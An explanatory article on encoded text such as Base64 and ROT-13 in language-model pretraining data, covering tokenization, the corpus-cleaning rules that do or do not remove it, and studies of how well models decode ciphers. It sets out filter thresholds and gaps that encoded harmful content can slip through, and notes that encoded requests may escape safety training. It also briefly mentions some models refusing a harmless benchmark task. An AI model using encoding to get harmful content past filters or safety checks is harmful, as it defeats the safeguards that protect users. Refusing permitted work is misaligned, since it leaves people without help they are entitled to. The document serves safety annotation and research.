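# Encoded Harmful Content in Pretraining Data and Its Safety Annotation

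## What encoded text is and how language models are trained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, code and books called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus is ordinary writing, but some is encoded text, which a person or program has rewritten by a reversible rule so that it no longer looks like ordinary writing. Programs often encode email attachments and images embedded in web pages, and forum users often encode puzzle answers to hide them from casual readers.

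Encoded text matters for safety because it can hide the kinds of harmful material that developers try to keep out of the corpus, or at least to label. Safety annotation means labelling training text to show whether, how and where it is harmful. A classifier that scores documents for harmfulness may give a low score to a string of apparently random letters, even if the letters decode to something harmful. How much this matters depends on what models can do with encoded text and what they learn from it during training.

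### Encoding and encryption

Security engineers distinguish "encoded" from "encrypted", though the two words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines encoding as the use of a system of symbols to represent information, with Morse code as the example. Encryption conceals the meaning of data by transforming it with a key. Shirey advises against using "encoding" to mean "encryption", since "encoding is not always meant to conceal meaning".

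Anyone who recognises a standard encoding can reverse it, because there is no secret to know. Josefsson (2006) warns in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the Internet standard for several common schemes, that they hide a password from the eye but give it no real protection. People have published technical logs without realising that an odd-looking string in them was their password. By contrast, neither a filter nor a language model can recover anything useful from strongly encrypted text without the key.

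Shirey's glossary counts simple letter-shift ciphers as ciphers because they have a key. But a 26-letter alphabet allows only 25 shifts that change the text, and a reader can try them all in minutes, so for training data these ciphers belong with encodings.

### The common forms

Base64 is an encoding for sending data through systems that accept only basic text characters. Computers store text as bytes, which are groups of eight bits, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. A Base64 encoder splits each set of three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Six bits have 64 possible values, each represented by one character from a fixed alphabet of uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits, "+" and "/". Three bytes therefore become four characters, which makes the text a third longer.

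Base64 encodes "Man" as "TWFu". The three letters have byte values 77, 97 and 110, which make 24 bits in total. Split into four groups of six, those bits give 19, 22, 5 and 46, which the Base64 alphabet maps to T, W, F and u. If the number of bytes is not a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last six-bit group with zero bits and adds one or two equals signs, which is why many Base64 strings end in "=".

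Hexadecimal is simpler. Each byte becomes two characters from the set 0–9 and A–F, so the text doubles in length and never needs padding.

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Julius Caesar used a shift of three. ROT-13 uses a shift of 13, which is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, so applying it a second time restores the original text. Spaces and punctuation are unchanged.

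Leetspeak is a looser change that swaps letters for digits or symbols that resemble them, and it has no fixed standard. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a paper on detecting disguised text, uses one mapping in which A becomes 4, E becomes 3, and both I and L become 1. Because I and L share a digit, the mapping can't be reversed exactly, and a reader has to guess from context which letter a "1" replaced. Look-alike characters are harder to spot. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international standard for written characters, gives the example of "paypal" spelled with the Cyrillic letter "а". The word looks the same on screen, but a computer treats it as a different string.

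The proverb "Many hands make light work." looks like this in each form:

| Form | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Many hands make light work. | 27 |
| Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu | 36 |
| Hexadecimal | 4d616e792068616e6473206d616b65206c6967687420776f726b2e | 54 |
| ROT-13 | Znal unaqf znxr yvtug jbex. | 27 |
| Leetspeak | M4ny h4nd5 m4k3 116h7 w0rk. | 27 |

The five rows have the same meaning and differ only in surface form, the characters in which a message is written. Some are harder to decode than others. ROT-13 always turns the letters "an" into "na", in both "Many" and "hands". In Base64, the result depends on where the letters fall within a group of three. "Man" becomes "TWFu", while the "and" of "hands" becomes "YW5k", so the shared "an" is no longer visible. Decoding ROT-13 takes only a table of 26 letters, but decoding Base64 also requires keeping track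 of position.

### How a tokenizer cuts up encoded text

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that a model can count the r's in the word only if it has learned how those pieces are spelled. A letter cipher poses the same difficulty, because its rule applies to letters and the model works with tokens.

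Whether a fragment gets its own token depends on how often it occurs. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes a common method called byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer's developers start from very small units and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

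For the proverb, the cuts might fall as follows. These splits are illustrations, and each real tokenizer has its own.

| Form | Illustrative split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Many · hands · make · light · work · . | 6 |
| ROT-13 | Z · nal · un · aq · f · z · nx · r · y · vt · ug · j · be · x · . | 15 |
| Base64 | TW · Fu · eS · Bo · YW · 5 · k · cy · Bt · YW · tl · IG · xp · Z · 2 · h · 0 · IH · dv · cm · su | 21 |

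Zychlinski and Kainan shifted every letter by three in a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, the original took 128 tokens and the shifted version 294, so the average token shrank from about 4.8 characters to 2.1. A shift cipher leaves the number of characters unchanged, so the whole increase came from how the tokenizer split the unfamiliar strings. Base64 text usually needs more tokens both because it has a third more characters and because it tends to break into short pieces.

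The number of tokens needed for a text of a given length depends on the kind of text and the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text and found that the number of characters per token differed nearly tenfold between emojis, at the low end, and essays or code. On the same material, the tokenizers differed by 20 to 50 per cent in most categories and by 100 per cent on numbers and emojis. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined a tokenizer with 131,072 entries and found that logic and mathematics symbols broke into rare fragments, while their spellings in basic characters took one or two common tokens. Look-alike letters from other alphabets may fragment similarly inside English words.

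An encoded document therefore takes up more of a training budget than the same content in plain text, and its tokens are less common in the training data, but neither of these makes it unreadable to the model.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the amount at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, which developers collect from books, code repositories, web pages and archives. An influential 2022 estimate found that about 20 tokens per model parameter (an adjustable number in the model) made the best use of a given amount of computing. Recent production systems use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so developers rely largely on automatic filters to decide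 what stays in it.

The task during pretraining is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Formally, it minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Suppose a web page shows the Base64 version of the proverb and then the plain version. A model that can apply the decoding rule will predict the plain words with near certainty, and one that cannot will have to guess. The loss rewards the rule. It takes no account of whether the decoded words are a proverb or something dangerous.

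After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains it to do so. Developers continue the same next-token training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant responds well. Most of the model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models work, describes instruction tuning as adapting general predictive abilities to conversation and specific tasks.

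Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Some of it uses further example dialogues, and much of the rest uses preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score answers as human judges would, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. If every example used in safety training is in ordinary language, the model gets no direct practice at declining the same requests in Base64.

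Real training pipelines don't always follow this sequence. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes models, lists the stages for several open models. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference optimization and a further alignment stage at the end. Many developers also add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, usually to add high-quality data or to extend the length of text a model can handle. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses this stage for safety training. Its training set mixes worked answers to prompts with plain prose documents, and the model learns from both by next-token prediction, much as it would from any other document.

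### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about encoded text in training data usually make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that encoded text teaches models to decode, that models act on decoded instructions without their usual caution, and that models learn harmful knowledge or habits from encoded documents.

*LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post, shows that ChatGPT and Gemini can correctly answer simple questions written entirely in Base64, such as what the capital of Finland is. The post attributes this skill to the large amount of Base64 on the web, along with tutorials about it, and argues that learning the rule is easier than memorising every instance. It describes training as filling in masked tokens, whereas these chat models predict the next token, but the same reasoning applies. The explanation is plausible, but the demonstration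 does not test it. The models might have learned the skill from tutorials, code or later fine-tuning. Better evidence would come from training otherwise identical models with and without encoded text, then testing them on strings that appear in neither corpus.

The same post discusses why models act on decoded instructions as a separate and less obvious puzzle, since some models decoded a question without answering it. The best guess there is that instruction tuning makes answering the default, much as a model answers a question in French without translating it first. To find out whether caution carries over along with helpfulness, researchers would have to give the same model the same requests in plain and encoded form. They would also have to check that the model understood the encoded requests, because a harmless reply may only mean that it could not read them.

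The claim about harmful learning is the most directly relevant to filtering a corpus, and it does not follow from either of the other two. A model that can decode a passage when asked has not necessarily absorbed the content of similar passages during training. It may have learned only which characters tend to follow which. To test the claim, researchers would train one model on harmful documents in encoded form, another on the same documents in plain form, and a third on neither, then question all three in ordinary language.

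Confusing the claims leads to the wrong remedy. If a model learned Base64 from programming tutorials and answers encoded requests too readily, deleting every harmful encoded document from its corpus would not fix the problem. Better safety training might, but researchers would still not know whether those documents had taught the model anything.

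## Where encoded text occurs in web corpora and what routine cleaning removes

The number of harmful encoded documents in a corpus depends on how much encoded text people and programs put on the web, and on how much of it developers discard before training. Developers clean web text mainly to remove menus, spam and nonsense. Few of their rules mention encoding, but many remove encoded pages anyway because those pages do not look like ordinary prose.

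### Sources of encoded text

Email and the protocol behind Usenet discussion groups are among the text-only channels that call for Base64, according to *A Natural Language Processing Approach for Instruction Set Architecture Identification* (2022). Encoded text also reaches the web from several other sources, some containing readable language and others only binary data.

| Where it occurs | Usual form | What decoding gives |
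|---|---|---|
| Forum posts hiding spoilers or puzzle answers | ROT-13 | Readable language |
| Tutorials | Base64, hexadecimal, ROT-13 | Readable language, often printed beside the encoded version |
| Raw email archives | Base64 | Message text or attachments |
| Images and fonts in web pages | Base64 | Binary data |
| Notebooks, which mix code, notes and results | Base64 | Mostly charts saved as images |
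| Configuration files | Base64 | Short settings, passwords and certificates |
| Access tokens and keys | Base64, hexadecimal | Mostly random bytes, sometimes a short readable record |
| Malicious code | Base64, hexadecimal | A script or program |

Encoded binary data produces very long strings that contain no prose. A PNG image in Base64 always begins with "iVBORw0KGgo", and a model can learn to predict that opening without learning anything about the picture. It can learn even less from random keys. CredSweeper, a tool that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, drops a suspicious Base64 string from its list of possible secrets if the string decodes to ordinary text.

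Emails contain readable text, some of it harmful, and their bodies are sometimes stored in Base64. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) assembled 6,867 emails, 4,904 of them phishing, and had to handle bodies encoded this way. Email programs decode them automatically, so the sender and the reader may never notice the encoding. But if someone publishes the raw messages, a web crawler collects the encoded version.

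People usually choose ROT-13 themselves. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a cipher that shifts letters by two places, which is consistent with forum users treating it as a convention.

Attackers encode the payload, the damaging part of a malicious program, so that nobody can read it in the file. *Base64 Tricks* (remy, 2023) explains that decoding Base64 strings to check their contents is a common task in cybersecurity, but doing this automatically can waste a lot of computing time. These payloads decode to instructions for a computer, a different hazard from a harmful passage written for people.

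### What text extraction removes

Developers of web corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. They first extract each page's text from its HTML, the code browsers use to display it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, did this for 96 snapshots with the program trafilatura, because Common Crawl's own text files kept too much menu text. Further cleaning produced FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

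Text extraction removes most embedded images and fonts because they sit inside HTML tags and style sheets, outside the visible text. A 30,000-byte image, for example, takes up 40,000 characters of Base64, all of which are removed. Extraction keeps Base64 that a page displays as text, such as an example in a tutorial. The encoded text that remains is therefore more likely to decode to readable language than the encoded text in the original HTML.

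Many developers also reject pages by web address. Penedo and colleagues used a blocklist to exclude adult sites. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) rejects every page from a blocklisted domain before analyzing its content, and then checks the rest of the address for banned words. These rules work as well on encoded pages as on plain ones, because encoding a page's text does not change its address.

### Quality rules on a fully encoded page

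Two older sets of cleaning rules still shape web corpora. One comes from C4, an English corpus of about 750 gigabytes that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) created in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The other, which DeepMind used for its Gopher model, is described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Penedo and colleagues took Gopher's thresholds and most of C4's rules, then added three of their own.

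A page containing only "Many hands make light work." fails in any form, including plain English, because C4 requires at least five sentences and Gopher at least 50 words. The table therefore applies the published rules to a 500-word article that includes the proverb, with each paragraph encoded in full. The results for language and perplexity tests are predictions, because they depend on how a trained model scores the text.

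| Rule | Base64 | ROT-13 | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: lines end in a full stop, "!", "?" or closing quotation mark | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| C4: lines have at least three words | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| C4: English with a probability of at least 0.99 | Probably removed | Probably removed | Probably removed |
| Gopher: mean word length of 3 to 10 characters | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Gopher: 80% of words contain a letter | Kept | Kept | Usually kept |
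| Gopher: at least two of eight common words | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| FineWeb: English score of at least 0.65 | Probably removed | Probably removed | Uncertain |
| Perplexity limit | Probably removed | Probably removed | Probably removed |

Base64 text fails several cleaning rules. It has no spaces, so the proverb becomes one 36-character word, and a whole paragraph becomes a word of several hundred characters. It also has no full stops, so C4's punctuation rule deletes every line.

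ROT-13 replaces each letter with another, so the proverb's words still average 4.4 letters, well within Gopher's limits. Gopher's common-word rule is the one that removes ROT-13 text. It requires at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with", which ROT-13 turns into "gur", "or", "gb", "bs", "naq", "gung", "unir" and "jvgu". Because ROT-13 also turns "or" into "be", an encoded article may well contain one of the eight words, but is unlikely to contain two.

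Leetspeak fails for the same reason. The mapping changes at least one letter in each of the eight words, so "the" becomes "7h3" and "with" becomes "w17h". Some short words turn into bare digits, such as "70" for "to", but Gopher allows up to a fifth of words to have no letters. NVIDIA's *filters.heuristic filter*, the documentation for a set of cleaning tools, describes an optional rule that discards documents with more than 15 per cent numbers. That rule would also remove a page with as high a share of digits as the leetspeak proverb, where they make up 10 of the 27 characters, or 37 per cent.

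Developers adopted common-word rules for roughly this purpose. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's methods to many languages, explains that a lack of common words helps identify gibberish and text in the wrong language. It uses a separate word list for each language and keeps the requirement of two common words.

Perplexity filters use a small language model to measure how predictable a page is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 325 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 325 equally likely tokens. A model trained on normal English will assign very low probability to ROT-13 words. According to Penedo and colleagues, the earlier corpus CC-100 includes only text with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) discarded documents with a perplexity above 325 or below 7. Gopher's developers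 considered ranking pages by likelihood but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because repetitive text can score well even when its quality is poor.

### Encoded text inside an English page

Most of these rules miss a short encoded passage on an otherwise English page because they test the page as a whole. The surrounding English gives the page the common words, punctuation and language score it needs to pass.

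C4 is a partial exception because some of its rules apply to single lines. It deletes the Base64 proverb if it has a line to itself, leaving the rest of the page, but keeps the proverb if it is quoted within an English sentence. It keeps the ROT-13 and leetspeak versions in either position. C4 also discards pages that contain a word from a list of obscenities, but this filter misses words encoded in Base64 or ROT-13 and leetspeak words with a swapped letter.

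Gopher's word-length rule permits long encoded strings. On an English page of 500 words averaging 4.7 characters, a single Base64 string would have to exceed 2,660 characters to push the average above 10. That is enough for almost 2,000 bytes of plain text, or more than 300 English words. Some developers use an even weaker version of the rule. Dolma, another open corpus, filters on median word length, according to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), and a single string barely changes the median, however long it is. *AboutMe* (2024) reports the same discrepancy in Dolma's version of the Gopher rules, which it reproduced with the median changed back to a mean.

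A limit on the longest word is more effective. NVIDIA's tools discard any document with a word of more than 1,000 characters, so an unbroken Base64 string can encode at most 750 bytes. According to the documentation, the rule comes from C4 and mostly seems to catch compressed JavaScript, but it is not in Raffel and colleagues' published list. A cleaning script hosted on Hugging Face tests individual words instead, so it can remove an over-long string and leave the rest of the page.

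Perplexity is also an average. If a model assigns a perplexity of 100 to the English part of a page and 100,000 to the encoded words, about 17 per cent of the words could be encoded before the whole page exceeded 325. A word-level model counts an unbroken Base64 string as a single improbable word, however much text it holds.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated pages, does not help either. Penedo and colleagues treated documents as copies if their five-word sequences were at least 75 per cent similar. An encoded article shares almost no such sequences with the original, so this method treats the two as unrelated.

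Tutorials are the most likely to pass these filters, since a typical tutorial is an English page with short encoded examples. Some are still lost because C4 rejects every page with a curly bracket, to exclude computer code. FineWeb has the same rule, which removed 2.8 per cent of tokens in a test. But Penedo and colleagues also made FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection of pages that a classifier rated as educational, and found that models trained on it predicted programming text better than models trained on FineWeb. Routine cleaning therefore tends to remove pages made up entirely of encoded text and to keep those that show plain text beside its encoding, which are more useful for learning to decode.

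### The StarCoder2 filter for encoded data

Developers usually don't apply rules written for prose to code. Gopher's developers applied their quality rules only to ordinary web pages, not to their separate collection of GitHub code. Developers of code corpora have to write their own rules, and some of these target encoded text directly.

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Name of the Stack v2*, describe the data for StarCoder2, a family of code models from the open research project BigCode. One of their filters searches source-code files for three patterns:

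- **Base64:** at least 64 consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, including equals signs and line breaks.
- **Hexadecimal:** at least eight consecutive bytes, each written as two hexadecimal digits, with or without a prefix such as "0x".
- **Unicode escapes:** at least eight consecutive character codes, each consisting of "\u" and four hexadecimal digits.

The filter removes the whole file if any match is longer than 1,024 characters, or if the matches together make up more than half of the file.

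Four Base64 characters hold three bytes, so 64 characters hold 48 bytes and 1,024 characters hold 768. At about six characters per English word, counting the space, those limits correspond to 8 words and about 130 words. The filter does not match runs shorter than 64 characters, so it would miss the 36-character Base64 proverb even if that were the entire file. It would also miss hundreds of separately quoted 60-character strings in one file, each holding 45 bytes of text, because the quotation marks break up the run.

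Between the two limits, whether the filter removes a file depends on the file's size. It removes a 1,000-character script containing a 600-character string, because the string fills more than half of the script, but it keeps a 5,000-character script containing the same string. For most programming languages, a slightly stricter rule also removes files with any line over 1,000 characters, so an unbroken string can encode at most 750 bytes. HTML, JSON, Markdown, XML and a few other formats may have lines of up to 100,000 characters, so the 1,024-character limit is the stricter one for them.

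Hexadecimal text without gaps between bytes does not match the hexadecimal pattern, but it matches the Base64 pattern once it reaches 64 characters, because every hexadecimal digit is also in the Base64 alphabet. The proverb's 54 hexadecimal characters are too few to match. ROT-13 and leetspeak match none of the patterns and also pass an accompanying rule that at least a quarter of a file's characters must be letters.

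Lozhkov and colleagues used this filter on source files from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of code. They applied different rules to other material. From pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, they removed files in which more than a quarter of the characters were hexadecimal. They converted notebooks into both plain scripts and a structured version that keeps the output of code cells, where notebooks store charts.

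They also scanned for malicious code, using the antivirus program ClamAV and extra signatures (patterns that identify known malware). The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and GitHub issues, but not documentation, Stack Overflow posts, Wikipedia, research papers, the OpenWebMath collection or a group of small mathematics and coding datasets. It removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009 per cent. These files matched malware signatures, whether or not they contained encoded text. A harmful passage written in prose would not match a malware signature, encoded or not.

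### Later and newer practice

Other code developers made similar choices. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes scanning the training data with ClamAV and replacing keys and passwords with placeholders. Lozhkov and colleagues also made these replacements, which should remove many randomly generated access tokens.

Later in 2024, Huang, Cheng and colleagues published a code corpus with a stricter definition of a suspicious string (*OpenCoder*, 2024). Their filter discards a file if more than 40 per cent of its characters belong to words of more than 20 characters inside quoted strings. They name Base64 as one kind of meaningless content that the rule is meant to remove. Twenty Base64 characters encode only 15 bytes, so even a text as short as the 36-character proverb would count, although a file with enough other text would still pass. A second rule discards files with more than 40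 per cent hexadecimal characters. Both thresholds vary slightly between programming languages.

Newer web corpora mostly keep the old rules or tighten them. NVIDIA's documentation still lists Gopher's word-length range and the 1,000-character limit as defaults. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, has a rule about mixed capitals within words, which are typical of Base64, and limits the standard deviation of word length to 5 characters. The standard-deviation limit is far stricter than a limit on the average. On a 500-word page whose words average 6 letters with a standard deviation of 3, one string of about 100 characters exceeds it. Such a string holds 75 bytes, compared with almost 2,000 under Gopher's rule.

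Some newer methods use a language model to do the cleaning. *UltraX* (2026) lets a model delete a garbled page, remove particular lines or replace part of a line, and instructs it to keep content when in doubt. The model instructions in *ReScraper* (2026) class random strings and encoding errors as gibberish. Such models could remove an encoded sentence from an English page, which most fixed rules cannot do. But the result depends on whether the model treats the sentence as noise or as content, such as a Base64 example in a tutorial.

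### How much encoded text remains

No published study appears to measure how much encoded text remains in a cleaned pretraining corpus or what share of that text is harmful, though closely related statistics exist.

*The Pile* (2021) reports the most frequent of about 40 billion different 13-item sequences in Common Crawl. Rows of dashes and other decorative characters came first, followed by broken HTML codes and standard forum text. Such a count provides little information about encoded messages, because the same message rarely appears thousands of times.

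Huang and colleagues found files containing only hexadecimal among the outliers in The Stack v2, the code collection behind StarCoder2, but did not report how many. Those files may have come from a version that had not been through the encoded-data filter. In Lozhkov and colleagues' totals, the collection's HTML shrank from 2,420 to 99 gigabytes between deduplication and training. That reduction came from several filters and a deliberate cut in the amount of HTML, so it does not measure the effect of removing encoded data alone.

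*AboutMe* measures how each Gopher rule affects real web pages and finds that the length and repetition rules reject the most. Even an exact count of pages that failed the word-length or common-word rules would include foreign-language text, product lists and spam as well as encoded text.

Even if only one token in a million in FineWeb belonged to an encoded passage, that would still be 15 million tokens.

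## How models learn to decode

The encoded text that survives cleaning gives a model some practice at decoding during pretraining. If that practice builds the skill, models should decode common forms well and rare forms badly, even when the rare forms are no harder. Researchers have tested this prediction several times, mostly with ciphers, and it has largely held up. There is much less evidence on whether the encoded text itself produces the skill.

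### Common and rare ciphers

Shift ciphers make a good test because one procedure decodes all 25 of them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, a team led by the linguist Thomas McCoy used them to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were leading models in 2023. The team encoded 100 sentences from an online news service with every shift from 1 to 25 and asked the models to decode them. Each prompt gave the shift and one example. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

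GPT-4 scored 0.82 on a shift of 1, 0.76 on a shift of 3 and about 0.50 on ROT-13. It scored below 0.03 on each of the other 22 shifts, including 0.02 on a shift of 2. A general rule that worked for shifts of 1 and 3 would also work for a shift of 2, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.21 on ROT-13 and zero on every other shift.

The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode are also the three most common in C4. A shift of 3 is common because of its link to Caesar, and a shift of 1 is common because it is the simplest textbook example. ROT-13 is over 100 times as common in C4 as a shift of 12, which GPT-4 could hardly decode.

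These frequencies are estimates. McCoy's team searched C4 for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", discarded false matches by hand (ROT2 is also the name of a gene), and counted each document once. The team therefore counted pages that discuss a cipher, whether or not they contain encoded text. The team also tried searching for encoded words, but got too many false matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. C4 is a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, and C4's cleaning rules remove most pages written entirely in ROT-13.

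Tokenization does not explain the failures. When McCoy's team asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9 per cent of them right.

GPT-4 writes common forms of Pig Latin more accurately than rare ones. English speakers form Pig Latin by moving a word's opening consonants to the end and adding "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy's team invented a version that adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 scored 0.39 at translating English into real Pig Latin and 0.13 at translating it into the invented version. Real Pig Latin also has several variants, which differ only in the syllable added to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, a public corpus, the team found 68 cases of the "way" variant, 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy rose with the variant's frequency, from 0.23 for the rarest to 0.42 for the most common.

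However, frequency had no significant effect on either model when translating the variants back into English. McCoy's team suggests that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. Frequency may therefore matter less for reading an encoding than for writing it, at least when a reader can guess the rule from the text.

One exception to the pattern is that GPT-4 decoded ROT-13 less well than shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3, even though ROT-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy's team had no firm explanation but suggested that the type of page may matter. ROT-13 appears mostly on forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts about ciphers. If this is the reason, a few tutorials that show a text in both plain and encoded form could teach a model more than many encoded posts.

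### Guessing the likely sentence

GPT-4 had partly learned the ROT-13 cipher, but it still decoded likely sentences much more accurately than unlikely ones. Its accuracy was 51 per cent for ordinary sentences and 13 per cent for sentences of scrambled, improbable words. A program that only replaced letters would do equally well on both.

McCoy's team explains this with Bayes' rule. To decode a message, a model has to find the output that maximises

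P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model has learned a cipher perfectly, P(input | output) is zero for every output except the right one, so P(output), the probability of the sentence itself, doesn't matter. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to several outputs, and is then more likely to choose the most ordinary one because its P(output) is higher. For example, when GPT-4 was given an encoded version of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it decoded the last word as "own".

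With rare shifts, the guesses had almost no connection to the input. On a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 68 single-character edits, compared with 3.4 for ROT-13. Several were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When McCoy's team asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of five shift-10 messages it had just decoded wrongly, on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave each a 1. So a fluent, confident answer is poor evidence that a model has decoded anything.

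### Decoding in written steps

The models in these tests mostly had to answer without writing out their working. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) examined what changes when a model does write it out, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They encoded seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on all 25 shifts.

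When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored zero on most shifts. Decoding one letter at a time raised its average to 32 per cent. Its score was nearly perfect on the same puzzle with numbers in place of letters. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic, so the remaining errors came from applying it to letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues found signs of calculation, memory and guessing in the letter-by-letter answers. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, which is a sign of calculation. A shift of n can be decoded by moving n steps backward or 26 − n steps forward, so the shortest route has min(n, 26 − n) steps. A shift of 25 takes only one step forward, and GPT-4 did well on it. If, for example, a model got each step right 99 per cent of the time, it would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93 per cent of the time with a shift of 1 (7 steps in total), but only 43 per cent of the time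 with a shift of 12 (84 steps). Some of GPT-4's errors came from confusing the two routes, such as moving 20 places forward instead of back.

Memorization helped all three models decode ROT-13. Decoding it takes 13 steps per letter in either direction, whereas every other shift takes fewer steps in one direction, so a model that only calculated would do worst on ROT-13. Instead, all three models had a spike in accuracy there.

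The researchers also compared GPT-4's written steps with its final answers. They counted the steps as right if the letters in them, when joined, spelled the correct word. The table shows the results for 100 words of each type.

| Words and shift | Both right | Only working right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, ROT-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Common words, shift of 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
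| Nonsense strings, ROT-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| Nonsense strings, shift of 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

GPT-4 decoded 70 of the 100 common words in ROT-13, but its written steps contained a mistake in 55 of those 70 cases. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that has worked out most of "mariner" can correct the rest. But no model would guess nonsense strings, and on those GPT-4 still reached the right answer despite faulty steps 19 times with ROT-13, though only once with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 also learned in pretraining to go straight from ROT-13 text to the answer.

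Much of GPT-4's improvement over direct answers came from writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to roughly the level of direct answers.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on a preview version of o1. The model decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the more common ROT-13 when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but it still did better on ROT-13 when the sentence was less likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the shift of 12, even where its accuracy was the same. Training in reasoning had made the frequency of a cipher matter much less, though it still had some effect. The likelihood of the hidden sentence also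 still mattered, with accuracy on shift ciphers ranging from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

### Base64 without written steps

*Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, measures how well models handle Base64 in a single attempt. Base64 is a harder case than a shift cipher. Each model has to encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words and web addresses to randomly generated keys. The models had no tools and wrote no reasoning, although GPT-5's reasoning could only be set to "minimal", not turned off.

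Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9 per cent of its answers perfect. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 65.8 per cent. Many failures were near misses. Counting answers at least 95 per cent similar to the right one as correct raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6 per cent. Three newer Claude models might have done better, but they refused the task or set off safety filters too often to be scored fairly.

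The random strings are the most useful for distinguishing memory from a learned procedure. A model may have seen "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=", the Base64 form of "Hello World", thousands of times, but it can't have memorised a string that a program has only just generated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58 per cent of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly encoded 42 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, could encode some common words but no random strings, which suggests that it relied mainly on memory.

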